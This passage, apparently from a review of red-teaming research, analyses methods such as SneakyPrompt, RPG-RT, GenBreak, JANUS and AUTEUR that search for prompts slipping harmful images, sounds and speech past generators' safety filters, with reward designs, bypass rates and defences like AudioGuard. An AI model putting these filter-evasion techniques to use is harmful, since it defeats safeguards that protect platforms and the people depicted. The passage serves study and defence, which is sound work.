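The gap between 9.5 queries and 1,094 is hard to attribute to learning alone. If random tokens succeed about once in 1,094 tries, a network that starts with random weights would have to improve those odds roughly a hundredfold within ten updates. Yang and colleagues credit their rules for stopping early as well as the learning, and the brute-force search was allowed 5,000 queries while the learned search was allowed 60. But if the learned search had simply given up sooner, its pictures should have been worse,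 and there is no sign that they were.

FID compares the statistics of two sets of images, and a lower score means the sets are more alike. Measured against a large collection of real harmful images, the pictures from reinforcement learning scored 132 and those from brute force 139. For comparison, unfiltered harmful pictures from Stable Diffusion scored 113 and pictures of cats and dogs 299. So the saving seems real, but its source is unclear. The threefold saving over TextFooler is probably a better guide to what the method adds, since few testers would choose brute force.

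Most of the replacement tokens aren't words, so an obvious defence is to block any prompt that contains unknown words. Yang and colleagues suggested this in an earlier version of the paper and tested it in the final version. They restricted the search to 10,000 common English words and combined each filter with a check for non-English words. The bypass rate on Stable Diffusion's own filter stayed at 100%, with 12.7 queries instead of 9.5, and on the text classifier it fell from 78.84% to 73.61%. The bypass rate of TextBugger, which relies on misspellings, fell much further, from 100% to 36.38%.

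### Results on DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2 blocked all of the original prompts. SneakyPrompt found an allowed rewording for 57.15% of them, after 24.5 queries on average. Of the older methods, TextBugger reached 1%, while TextFooler, BAE, two collections of hand-made prompts and one earlier optimisation method all scored 0%. The optimisation method was at a disadvantage because it was designed to produce a chosen kind of image from meaningless tokens with no filter present.

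How many of the allowed prompts produced harmful pictures is less clear, because the two versions of the paper define the bypass rate differently. The final version counts every new prompt that the filter allowed. The earlier version gives the same figures but counts a prompt only if its picture also kept the harmful meaning. The 57.15% is therefore close to an attack success rate only under the earlier definition. The pictures from DALL-E 2 had an FID of 187 against the real harmful images, compared with 132 for those that passed Stable Diffusion's filter. That suggests a weaker match, though DALL-E 2's different drawing style could explain some of the difference.

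DALL-E 2's filter was also the only closed one in the study, which the paper's reviewers listed as a concern. Yang and colleagues replied that many other services had no well-documented programming interface or charged too much.

### Sending the same prompt again

After a successful search, the tester can reuse the prompt it found without searching again. On Stable Diffusion's own filter, reused prompts passed only 69.35% of the time. The generator builds each picture from random noise, which is set by a number called the seed, so a new seed gives a different picture. One picture may show a cat half hidden by a cushion and another may show the whole cat, and a filter that checks pictures can allow the first and block the second.

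The search makes this worse because it stops at the first success. If a prompt's pictures pass the filter four times in ten, the program may record a success on a lucky seed, but the prompt will fail on most later attempts. The successful prompts were also close to the boundary. Yang and colleagues could read the scores of the filters they ran themselves, rescaled so that anything above 0.5 counts as harmful. For the three harmful-content filters that check pictures, the original prompts averaged between 0.55 and 0.89 and the successful rewordings between 0.41 and 0.47. The reuse rate fell when they required a higher similarity to the original request, since a picture that matches the request better is also nearer to what the filter blocks.

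A filter that checks only the prompt returns the same result each time a prompt is reused. Reused prompts therefore passed the word list and the text classifier every time, and would keep passing until someone changed the filter.

The reused prompts also passed DALL-E 2's filter every time. This would be expected if the filter decided mainly from the prompt, and a tester might use the same method to learn something about whether a closed filter checks prompts or images. But an image filter might also have passed the pictures if many had lost their harmful content. Their FID was 243, closer to the figure for cats and dogs than to the figure for unfiltered harmful pictures. Yang and colleagues say that the reused prompts did generate harmful images, but FID describes a whole set of pictures and can't show how many were harmful.

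### Scoring candidates offline

The standard version sends every candidate to the target. Yang and colleagues also built a version that screens candidates first with a surrogate, an openly available CLIP text encoder. For each candidate it computes

$$\text{score} = 1 - \lVert E(\text{candidate}) - E(\text{original}) \rVert$$

where $E$ is the surrogate's embedding and the program rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. The policy network proposes candidates and learns from these scores, without any queries, until one reaches 0.60. Only then does the program query the target. If the filter allows the prompt, the search ends. If not, the network receives the usual penalty and goes back to proposing candidates offline.

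| | Scoring the returned picture | Scoring the text offline |
|---|---|---|
| Average queries | 9.5 | 2.2 |
| Bypass rate, new search | 100% | 96.42% |
| Bypass rate, reused prompts | 69.35% | 55.25% |
| FID against real harmful images | 132 | 169 |

The offline version uses about seven fewer queries per prompt, but its pictures are further from the harmful reference set. It accepts the first prompt that passes the filter, whatever the picture shows, because it assumes that texts with nearby embeddings lead to similar pictures. The surrogate approximates how the generator processes the prompt and has no information about the filter, so a candidate can score 0.9 offline and still have no chance of passing.

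Some of the difference may come from the choice of tokens rather than the scoring. The offline version used only 625 tokens, each at most three characters long. In a separate test of the standard version, Yang and colleagues found that allowing longer tokens raised both the number of queries and the reuse rate.

The standard version also needs a surrogate to embed the original prompt, but the choice of surrogate made little difference for this version. The search took 9.6 queries on average with the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion and 9.5 with a different one, though the matching encoder gave slightly better pictures. This helps an outside tester, who usually can't know which encoder a closed service runs.

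### Are larger filters harder to get past?

Yang and colleagues have thin evidence for their conclusion that a filter's robustness rises with its number of parameters, which they say holds on all their measures for both new and reused prompts. The largest filter, the text classifier with 67 million parameters, had the lowest bypass rate for new searches on Stable Diffusion. But the search needed more queries against the CLIP-based classifier, which is about 310 times smaller, and reused prompts passed the largest filter every time.

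The parameter counts are also questionable. The table lists Stable Diffusion's own filter as having 0 parameters, which leaves out the CLIP image encoder it depends on, with about 300 million. If the count included the encoder, this filter and the CLIP-based classifier would be the two largest in the table, yet the search got past Stable Diffusion's filter in 9.5 queries. The effect of size can't be isolated with so few filters, which also differ in their training data and in whether they check text or images.

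Later evidence suggests that size is not the explanation. *AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) re-tested SneakyPrompt and found a lower success rate than the original paper had. It also ran prompts that SneakyPrompt had produced through other filters. Four commercial moderation services, which mostly rely on large models, flagged between 0% and 81% of them. A small open text classifier, apparently the one from Yang and colleagues' test, flagged 90%. But it also flagged 35% of ordinary photo captions, so it seems to have caught more mainly because it was stricter.

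Wang and colleagues' own filter, AEIOU, uses measurements from inside the generator's text encoder and adds very little computation. They built it on three encoders of different sizes, and it flagged 98% or 99% of SneakyPrompt's prompts on each. SneakyPrompt produced no harmful images from 100 starting prompts when they let it search directly against AEIOU. Wang and colleagues were testing their own defence, but their results suggest that what a filter measures can matter more than its size.

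### Disclosure and what became of the targets

Yang and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI through its online portal and by email, and received no response. They told Stability AI in a video call, and the company said it would like to work with them on more robust filters.

Both targets are now out of date. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company removed DALL-E 2 from its programming interface on 12 May 2026, and Notebookcheck's *DALL-E leaves ChatGPT on August 30* (2026) reported that ChatGPT would lose its last DALL-E option that summer. OpenAI announced in November that gpt-image-2, one of the replacements it had recommended, would shut down in February 2027. Stability AI has released several newer generators since Stable Diffusion 1.4. Outside testers can no longer repeat the DALL-E 2 half of the study, but anyone with a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its filter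 can still repeat the other half.

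## Language models trained to write test prompts for image services

SneakyPrompt's policy network restarts from random weights for every blocked prompt, so nothing learned about a filter carries over to the next prompt. Cao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*, store that knowledge in a language model. Their system, RPG-RT, has the model reword harmful requests, sends the rewordings to the target, and trains the model on the responses. The trained model can reword a request it has never seen without a new search.

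The language model is a version of Vicuna-7B without safety training, because a safety-trained model might refuse the task. In each round it writes 30 rewordings of every request, and the program then trains it on the results. A standard run has ten rounds.

### What a refusal is worth

RPG-RT sorts the target's responses into refusals, harmless pictures and harmful pictures. It does not identify which filter caused a refusal. A separate detector classifies each returned picture as harmful or harmless. For nudity, the main category in the tests, the detector was NudeNet, an open classifier.

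Cao and colleagues rank harmful pictures above everything else but leave refusals and harmless pictures unranked against each other. SneakyPrompt's rewards in effect put refusals last, which is a natural choice because a refusal returns no picture. Cao and colleagues don't do this because a refusal suggests the picture would have been harmful, which is part of what the tester wants. For example, if a filter blocks cats and a prompt for a cat on a cushion returns an empty cushion, the prompt may have passed only because the cat is gone. Ranking it above every refused prompt would train the model to leave out the cat.

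This argument works best for filters that check pictures, because a refusal from a word list is weak evidence of harm. But RPG-RT doesn't rank refusals above harmless pictures, so a misleading refusal has a limited effect.

### Scoring the pictures that come back

The program also needs to rank pictures of the same type against each other. CLIP similarity compares whole pictures, so an empty windowsill and a cat in a car park might score about the same when the tester wants a cat on a windowsill.

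RPG-RT therefore trains a small scoring model on top of CLIP's image encoder, which stays fixed. A single layer turns a picture's embedding $x$ into a harm score $h(x)$ between 0 and 1 and a remainder $r(x)$, a list of numbers meant to describe everything else. The training pictures come from the queries. For each original request, the program picks one harmful picture $x^+$ and one harmless picture $x^-$ at random. The ranking loss pushes the harm score of the first above that of the second:

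$$L_{\text{harm}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sigma\big(h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the harmful picture scores 0.7 and the harmless one 0.4, that pair's loss is 0.55. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 0.85.

Three more losses shape the remainder. The first keeps it the same for both pictures in a pair. The second makes the similarity between remainders from different requests match the CLIP similarity of the harmless pictures. The third requires that the original embedding can be rebuilt from the harm score and the remainder together. When Cao and colleagues removed the ranking loss, the attack success rate against Stable Diffusion 1.4's own filter fell from 43.16% to 25.16%.

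The split is probably less clean than it was designed to be. The two pictures in a pair come from different rewordings, so they can differ in setting as well as in harm, but the losses treat the whole difference as harm. The scoring model agreed well with the detector on pictures it was not trained on (an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect). However, that test used a separately fitted threshold for each original request and did not compare the scores with human judgements.

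### Ranking four answers

To rank two pictures of the same type, the program combines harm with similarity to the original request:

$$\text{score} = h(x) + c \cdot s(x)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the average cosine similarity between the picture's remainder and the remainders of reference pictures, which the tester makes by running the original request on a generator without safety measures. The weight $c$ is normally 2.

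Suppose the request is "a cat asleep on a windowsill", the filter blocks cats, and four rewordings get these invented answers:

| Rewording | Answer | Type | $h$ | $s$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No picture | Refusal | – | – | – |
| B | An empty windowsill | Harmless | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| C | A faint cat on a windowsill | Harmful | 0.60 | 0.70 | 2.00 |
| D | An obvious cat in a car park | Harmful | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.80 |

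C and D both rank above A and B because of their type, and C ranks above D because of its score. A and B are not ranked against each other, so the program gets five of the six possible training pairs.

With $c$ = 1, C would score 1.30 and D 1.35, reversing their order. In tests against Stable Diffusion's own filter, raising $c$ from 1 to 3 cut the success rate from 77.72% to 23.05%, while the average CLIP similarity to the reference pictures rose from 0.66 to 0.74. Any success rate for RPG-RT therefore depends on how closely the pictures were meant to match the request.

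If the target refuses all 30 rewordings of a request, the program gets no pairs from that request. If the target never returns a harmful picture, the program can't use its queries to train the scoring model. Cao and colleagues report that neither problem stopped a run, even on commercial services.

### Direct preference optimization

The program trains the language model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO makes the better text in each pair more likely and the worse text less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model. If $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives a rewording, $\pi_0$ is the frozen copy's probability, $w$ is the better rewording and $l$ the worse one, the loss for one pair is

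$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)}\right]\right)$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. Before training, the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of C and halves that of A, the loss for that pair falls to 0.63 with $\beta$ = 0.1.

DPO suits a target that refuses queries because DPO needs only a ranking. SneakyPrompt had to make up a number for each blocked query, but RPG-RT only has to specify which answers rank above a refusal. However, DPO ignores the size of the differences, so scores of 2.0 and 1.9 have the same effect on training as scores of 2.0 and 0.2.

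### Results on nineteen systems

In 2025, Cao and colleagues tested RPG-RT on 19 systems. Six were Stable Diffusion 1.4 with different filters, eight used different methods for removing harmful content from a generator, three were generators with safer training, and two combined defences. For each request, they generated 30 images and measured the share that passed any filters and were flagged by NudeNet. RPG-RT had the highest rate on 18 of the 19, even compared with methods that had access to the model's internals. The table shows seven of the systems.

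| Target | RPG-RT | SneakyPrompt | FLIRT | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 63.19% | 43.12% | 30.00% | 43.12% |
| GuardT2I, a learned prompt filter | 32.49% | 13.44% | 25.69% | 25.69% |
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | 43.16% | 14.39% | 14.91% | 14.91% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 41.15% | 12.53% | 26.14% | 44.88% |
| AdvUnlearn, which removes concepts | 40.35% | 0.74% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
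| Stable Diffusion 3 | 97.26% | 17.96% | 36.14% | 60.04% |
| Own filter, text classifier and Safe Latent Diffusion | 13.89% | 4.78% | 5.67% | 5.67% |

SneakyPrompt's rate is 14.39% here and 100% in its own paper, mainly because that paper counted prompts that passed and this one counts individual harmful pictures. The combined defences in the last row performed best, but still let through about one harmful picture in seven attempts.

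NudeNet classified the responses during RPG-RT's training and also determined which final attacks counted as successes. Some of RPG-RT's lead could therefore come from producing images that NudeNet tends to flag, although this seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on AdvUnlearn.

The trained model also worked on requests that were not in its training data. On 94 such requests, it reached 37.94% against Stable Diffusion's own filter without further training. The best competing method reached 15.57%, even though the competing methods could run a new search for each request.

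The resource comparison lists 9,000 queries and about 24 hours of computing to train RPG-RT. The query count matches 30 requests with 30 rewordings in each of ten rounds. SneakyPrompt used 50 queries per request and FLIRT used 1,000. After training, RPG-RT needs about two seconds and no search queries to reword a new request. It uses fewer queries in total than SneakyPrompt after about 180 requests, so a tester with only a handful would have little reason to train a model.

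### DALL-E 3, Leonardo.ai and SDXL

The tests on commercial services were much smaller, with only ten requests. On OpenAI's DALL-E 3, RPG-RT had a success rate of 31.33%, against 4.67% for SneakyPrompt, 0.67% for Ring-A-Bell (which searches for prompts using an open text encoder) and 0% for FLIRT. SneakyPrompt reached 22.67% on Leonardo.ai and 11.67% on an online service running Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Cao and colleagues report that their own method, RPG-RT, had at least twice the success rate of any rival on both services.

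The 31.33% rate is 94 out of 300 pictures, with 30 pictures for each of ten requests. Pictures from the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 300. The gap between the methods on DALL-E 3 is large enough to make their ranking fairly convincing, but the rate could change a lot with ten different requests.

### FLIRT: examples in place of training

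*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier approach that does not change the language model's weights. The model's instructions include a short list of example prompts, initially written by people, and the model writes a similar new prompt. If the new prompt produces a harmful picture, it can replace one of the examples. In the most successful version, the program scores each prompt by adding the harm probabilities from two classifiers, and a new prompt replaces the lowest-scoring example if its own score is higher. If the examples score 1.6, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5, a new prompt that scores 0.8 would replace the one that scores 0.5.

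FLIRT needs a picture for each success and a graded score from the tester's own classifiers. Refusals and harmless pictures don't improve its later prompts, because neither changes the list of example prompts it works from. Each run used 1,000 queries and required no training.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, 85.2% of this version's prompts succeeded, but only 57.1% were unique. With one safety setting on, 90.8% succeeded and 30.8% were unique. Mehrabi and colleagues explain that the model keeps repeating a prompt once it finds one that works. One remedy could be to add variety to the score. Another is to replace only the most recent example, which gave 63.1% success and 94.2% unique prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 without the safety setting.

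FLIRT still performs fairly well on open generators. In the 2026 tests of ADVPIE by Ma and colleagues, FLIRT reached 24.14% on safety-trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 according to LLaVA Guard, almost the same as ADVPIE. On FLUX.1-schnell, FLIRT reached 40.50%, about nine points below ADVPIE. Other testers have since adapted FLIRT to audio. A related system, ICER, from *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay and Semantic-Preserving Prompt Rewriting* (2024), also reuses past attempts as examples.

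### GenBreak: practising on a surrogate

A tester can avoid sending thousands of queries to a commercial service by training on a surrogate, a stand-in model that the tester runs. *GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, against open versions of Stable Diffusion with two prompt filters and an image filter attached. It then sent the finished prompts to commercial services.

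The model first learned from example prompts, including about 2,000 per category that had scored well in earlier attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Reinforcement learning followed. The model writes a group of prompts from the same starting prompt, and training favours those that earn more than the group's average. The main parts of the reward are

$$R = \lambda_1 H + \lambda_2 H \cdot [\text{allowed}]$$

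where $H$ is the harm score of the picture, averaged over up to three judges, and the bracket is 1 if every filter allows the query and 0 otherwise. Further rewards favour varied prompts, varied pictures and prompts without explicit words.

With both weights at 1 and a filter meant to block cats, an allowed cat picture with $H$ = 0.9 earns 1.8. The same picture earns 0.9 if the filter blocks it, and an allowed picture of an empty cushion with $H$ = 0.05 earns 0.1. A blocked cat thus earns much more than an allowed cushion, and a faint blocked cat earns a different reward from an obvious one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this training needs harm scores for blocked pictures, which is a problem with closed services.

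The commercial tests used 100 selected prompts per category, each sent once. CRT, the comparison method, also trains a language model with rewards for harm and variety, but not for getting past a filter.

| Service | Category | GenBreak prompts allowed | GenBreak attack success rate | CRT attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.ai | Nudity | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| Leonardo.ai | Violence | 83% | 67% | 55% |
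| Leonardo.ai | Hate | 96% | 65% | 38% |
| fal.ai | Nudity | 42% | 30% | 22% |
| fal.ai | Violence | 100% | 80% | 74% |
| fal.ai | Hate | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| Stability AI | Nudity | 95% | 47% | 0% |

The nudity results are the most informative, because the services blocked many prompts in that category. Fal.ai allowed at least 99% of both methods' violence and hate prompts, so those rows mostly measure what the generator draws. Wang and colleagues knew that explicit words triggered Leonardo.ai's filter and introduced the reward for avoiding them partly for that reason, so the Leonardo.ai result is not an entirely blind transfer.

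The choice of surrogate also affects how well the prompts transfer. When Cao and colleagues moved trained RPG-RT models between targets, a model trained on Stable Diffusion 2, without a separate filter, succeeded 6.46% of the time against Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its own filter. A model trained directly against that filter succeeded 43.16% of the time, and it reached 51.54% when moved to Stable Diffusion 2. Training on a surrogate with no filter doesn't teach the language model to avoid one, which probably helps explain why GenBreak's prompts transferred well.

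GenBreak is trained without querying the commercial target, and testing each finished prompt takes one query. But the local work is considerable. For each category, collecting the example attacks alone took 20 attempts on each of 500 starting prompts, or 10,000 pictures.

### JANUS and DREAM: searching over distributions of prompts

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, dispense with the language model. Their system, also called JANUS, learns a probability distribution over prompts and then draws test prompts from it. It starts with two distributions, one centred on the harmful request ($N_t$) and one on a version without the harmful words ($N_c$), and mixes them:

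$$p_\alpha = \alpha N_t + (1-\alpha) N_c$$

Building the two distributions needs only text embeddings. The search against the target then adjusts a single number, $\alpha$. For a cat filter, one distribution might centre on "a cat asleep on a windowsill" and the other on "asleep on a windowsill". A high $\alpha$ gives more explicit prompts, which the filter tends to block, while a low $\alpha$ gives prompts that pass but tend to leave out the cat.

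The program draws some prompts, queries the target, and rewards each prompt with the picture's harm score if the target allows it and 0 if not, plus a term that keeps the distribution spread out. It then moves $\alpha$ in proportion to

$$R(p)\,\frac{N_t(p) - N_c(p)}{\alpha N_t(p) + (1-\alpha)N_c(p)}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ = 0.5 and a prompt is four times as likely under $N_t$ as under $N_c$. The fraction is (4 − 1)/2.5 = 1.2, so a reward of 0.8 raises $\alpha$ by 0.96 times the step size. A refusal and a completely harmless picture both get a reward of about 0. Similarly, RPG-RT does not rank one above the other.

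JANUS needs only a picture or a refusal from the target, and the tester's own classifier supplies the harm score. Zheng and colleagues measured its running time at about 88 seconds per success on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, compared with 82 seconds for SneakyPrompt. These times don't show what a tester would pay on a service that charges for each picture.

On that model, 43.15% of JANUS's prompts produced at least one harmful picture that passed the filters in eight attempts, compared with 25.30% for the best rival. The rates were far lower on the commercial services, at 3.39% on DALL-E 3 and 2.59% on Midjourney. The DALL-E 3 figure is uncertain because the paper's test of the system's components gives 1.39% for the full method. The best rival scored 2.13% on DALL-E 3, so JANUS's lead on that service is also uncertain.

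RPG-RT's 31.33% success rate on DALL-E 3 is many times higher than JANUS's, although JANUS had eight chances per prompt. The two studies used different requests and judges, and OpenAI may have changed its filters between them. SneakyPrompt, which both studies ran, also scored lower in the JANUS study (0.72%) than in the RPG-RT study (4.67%), so the difference between the RPG-RT and JANUS methods probably explains only part of the gap.

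DREAM, which Li, Wang and colleagues first described in 2025, also models a distribution of prompts. Zheng and colleagues group it with methods that train a separate prompt generator on rewards from the target, and argue that such methods need much more computation than JANUS.

### Tests of newer services

*Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tests more recent services with MIND, a method in which a language model revises a small group of prompts over up to ten rounds without any training. On 95 requests for sexual images, the best version's success rate, as measured by NudeNet, was 91.58% with Alibaba's Wan-2.5, 86.32% with ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 and 70.52% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro image model. When a success also had to resemble the original request, the rates fell to 81.05%, 72.63% and 57.89%.

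MIND ranks refusals lowest, unlike RPG-RT. A written refusal earns 0, a blacked-out picture earns 0.01, and a harmless picture earns half its CLIP similarity to the request. MIND also uses the type of failure to estimate whether the target mainly checks words or pictures. On SDXL, replacing this feedback with yes-or-no signals raised the average number of queries from 14.33 to 23.4 and lowered the success rate from 97.89% to 84.21%. This result supports separating the types of failure, but it doesn't show how to rank them, because the experiment removed the distinctions and the study did not include RPG-RT.

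The other study, *TYPO* (2026), tested attacks on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Nano Banana Pro, Qwen-Image-2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite.

For some kinds of harm, a tester hardly needs to search for prompts that get past the filter. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) sent eleven recent generators 669 fixed requests for pictures whose danger lies in their use, such as forged records or diagrams of dangerous procedures. The generators refused 2.45% of the requests on average, and GPT-Image-2 refused the most, at 5.38%, so a search that learns from refusals would have few to learn from. Five dedicated safety classifiers, given only the pictures, caught between 1.6% and 44% of a sample that people had confirmed as harmful.

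None of these 2026 tests covers OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2.5 models.

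## Tests of sound, speech and video generators

*AUTEUR*, a November 2026 paper, presents a system of the same name that tests sound-effect generators. The system trains a language model to write test prompts, as RPG-RT does for images, and revises each prompt based on the resulting sound, much as ART does with pictures. Its developers used it to test two open models, AudioLDM and TangoFlux, and two commercial services, Kling and ElevenLabs Sound Effects v2. Every clip lasted ten seconds.

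The four categories of harm (hate, violence and self-harm, shocking sounds, and illegal activities) come from an earlier set of tests. *TTA-Bench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines toxic audio as sound that expresses aggression, discomfort or socially inappropriate behaviour, with or without words. Text-based filters have trouble with toxic audio that has no words. For example, a filter that reads transcripts cannot detect a wordless scream.

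### What AUTEUR learns

AUTEUR's language model writes a structured plan for each clip. If a filter blocks requests for cat noises, for example, the plan might have a long, rising yowl as its main sound, an alley at night as its situation, a rattling bin lid as a background cue, and a raspy, agitated voice. A fixed program joins these parts into one description, which goes to the filter and then to the generator.

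The model first learns from example plans that an AI wrote and people reviewed. Reinforcement learning follows. For each requested sound, the model writes four plans, and each resulting clip earns

$$R = 0.8\,H + 0.1\,f_{\text{scene}} + 0.1\,f_{\text{voice}}$$

The last two terms measure how well the clip matches the scene and voice in the original request. The harm score $H$ is a weighted average of scores from two language models that accept audio, Qwen3-Omni (weight 0.7) and Audio Flamingo 3 (weight 0.3). All scores lie between 0 and 1, and a blocked plan gets 0.

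Training favours plans that earn a higher reward than the average of the other three, with a penalty for drifting far from the model produced by the first stage of training. If the rewards are 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, the best plan is 0.43 above the average of the others and the blocked one is 0.5 below it. A harmless clip can still earn some reward for matching the scene, so AUTEUR tends to rank harmless clips above blocks, a ranking RPG-RT is designed to avoid. Training took 27 updates, which is 108 queries if each update covers one requested sound, as in the published algorithm. RPG-RT used 9,000.

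The trained model then writes a plan for each test case and can revise it up to 20 times. Audio Flamingo 3 first scores the clip without seeing the prompt, so the prompt can't bias the score. It then compares the clip with the description and reports what is missing or wrong. The language model uses this report to change the situation, the cues or the voice, but it must keep the main sound.

The search stops when Audio Flamingo 3 gives an allowed clip a harm score of at least 0.5 and places it in the intended category. A different model, Qwen2-Audio, then scores the chosen clip once, and the case counts as a success only if this score is also at least 0.5. Qwen2-Audio is not used in the search, but it comes from the same family as the model that supplies most of the training reward.

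### Results on four sound generators

The developers adapted two image methods, FLIRT and PGJ, as baselines. PGJ replaces sensitive phrases with descriptions of things that people perceive as similar. They ran both methods on the open models only. The percentages are consistent with 160 test cases per target, 40 in each category.

| Target | AUTEUR | FLIRT | PGJ | AUTEUR's average attempts per case |
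|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM | 71.9% | 60.6% | 43.1% | 8.74 |
| TangoFlux | 79.4% | 68.8% | 69.4% | 7.56 |
| Kling | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested | 2.39 |
| ElevenLabs | 73.8% | Not tested | Not tested | 5.16 |

Kling's filter eventually allowed 99.4% of the cases, so the Kling result is weak evidence that a method can get past a filter. ElevenLabs allowed about 90%. On the open models, the developers used Llama Guard 3, a text classifier, as the prompt filter, and AUTEUR had a bypass rate of 86.2%.

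When Wang and colleagues sent openly harmful prompts to ten open generators, with no search, human listeners rated between 69.7% and 95.0% of each generator's clips toxic. AudioLDM, which had the lowest overall rate, reached about 76% on the four categories that AUTEUR uses. That is slightly above AUTEUR's 71.9%, although AUTEUR also had to pass a text filter and two automatic judges. AUTEUR's search therefore seems to be needed mainly to find a description that the text filter will accept.

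The format of the plan also mattered more than the reinforcement learning. Across the two open models, AUTEUR succeeded in 75.6% of cases. Without reinforcement learning the rate fell to 63.1%, and without the description of the voice it fell to 35.3%.

Seven students from the developers' laboratory checked each clip from the open models. The majority agreed with the automatic verdict on harm for 88.9% of clips and confirmed 86% of the successes. If the 86% also applies to AUTEUR's own clips, its combined rate would fall from 75.6% to about 65%. The listeners could see the original request, which may have made the harm easier to hear.

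Wordless sound poses a further difficulty because a scream from an assault and a scream from an accident can sound the same. Revising the text to change one into the other may reverse the filter's verdict while leaving the clip almost unchanged. It is then debatable whether the filter missed a harmful sound or correctly allowed an ambiguous one.

### Speech: often no filter to search against

A user of a text-to-speech model supplies the exact words, so a tester doesn't need to search for a prompt that produces them and only has to check whether the model will read them aloud. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested five models this way in *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats*. Two of them, Google TTS and ByteDance's IndexTTS, are conventional systems that only turn text into speech. The other three use audio-language models, which are language models that can also take in or produce sound.

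The researchers used 413 hateful English comments from YouTube and Reddit, 881 harmful Chinese posts, and 62 sentences of their own, each with one harmful word. They sent every sentence to every model ten times. The table gives the share of all attempts that each model refused, and the share of sentences that it refused all ten times.

| Model | English comments: attempts | English comments: all ten times | Chinese posts: attempts | Chinese posts: all ten times |
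|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TTS | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IndexTTS | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 87.0% | 80.1% | 36.1% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | 42.8% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 9.9% | 9.2% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The conventional models read everything aloud and showed no sign of any safety mechanism. An automated search would have had nothing to get past.

GPT-4o-mini-audio was fairly consistent on the English comments. It refused 80.1% of them ten times in a row, compared with the roughly 25% expected if each attempt had an independent 87% chance of refusal. GPT-4o-mini-tts was much less consistent, and repeating the request got past its refusals at least once for 86.4% of the English comments. OpenAI built GPT-4o-mini-tts on GPT-4o-mini-audio, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra training for speech may have weakened its safeguards. They attribute the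 weaker results on Chinese to a shortage of Chinese safety data.

They then disguised the text in five ways, which greatly reduced refusal rates. These were mostly fixed transformations, not guided by a graded score. One defence checked the text that an audio-language model produces alongside its speech, before releasing either. On GPT-4o-mini-audio, this caught between 57% and 93% of the disguised requests, depending on the disguise and on how far the check could undo it. A platform that receives only the finished recording has to transcribe it first, which gives an uploader the chance to tamper with the sound.

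Chen and colleagues measured harm by running text classifiers on transcripts. This method suits a study of which words a model will say, but it gives a sentence the same score whether the voice sounds bored or threatening.

### How well filters hear harm

Chen and colleagues knew of no available detector that finds harm in the sound itself. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, built a filter that does. One part checks the recording for particular voices, such as a child's or a public figure's, and for sounds such as gunfire. A separate part transcribes the speech and classifies the words.

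Rules then combine the two sets of scores. A rule can block a clip when a voice score $s$ and a content score $c$ both reach their thresholds:

$$s \geq \tau_s \quad \text{and} \quad c \geq \tau_c$$

Suppose a platform bans children's voices in advertisements for cat food, and both thresholds are 0.5. A clip that scores 0.8 for a child's voice and 0.7 for cat food is blocked. The same words in an adult's voice score 0.1 for a child's voice and pass, but a filter that checks only the transcript would give both clips the same result.

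Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with general audio-language models prompted to act as filters. Their test set includes harmless clips with alarming sounds or words. They kept harmful clips only if an ordinary transcript check had missed them, so the set is harder than normal traffic for a filter that relies on words.

| What the filter has to get right | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
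|---|---|---|---|
| Speech: whether the words are safe | 93.6% | 93.4% | 84.6% |
| Speech: both the words and the voice | 83.2% | 35.7% | 28.9% |
| Harmful sounds without speech | 87.6% | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| ElevenLabs test clips: both the words and the voice | 89.0% | 73.2% | 40.0% |

Gemini 3 was about as good as AudioGuard at judging words, so most of its errors on speech probably concern the voice. But the voice task included naming public figures, which a general-purpose model may not be trained to do or may decline to do. On four test sets from other groups, which put less weight on who is speaking, AudioGuard beat Gemini 3 by only 1.3 to 6.3 percentage points.

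Kang and colleagues also report accuracy on sound alone, but those figures conflict with the ones above. On the ElevenLabs clips, they report that AudioGuard got the sound right 79.0% of the time and both the sound and the words right 89.0% of the time. The second figure can't be higher than the first, since getting both right includes getting the sound right.

The same comparison included the two models that supply AUTEUR's harm reward, Qwen3-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3. On sounds without speech, they scored 60.7% and 59.7% respectively. The published prompt asked about the speaker and the content but did not mention sound effects, which may have lowered both scores. Even so, a search that relies on these models may miss harmful sounds that they don't recognise.

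### TEAR: scoring a video over time

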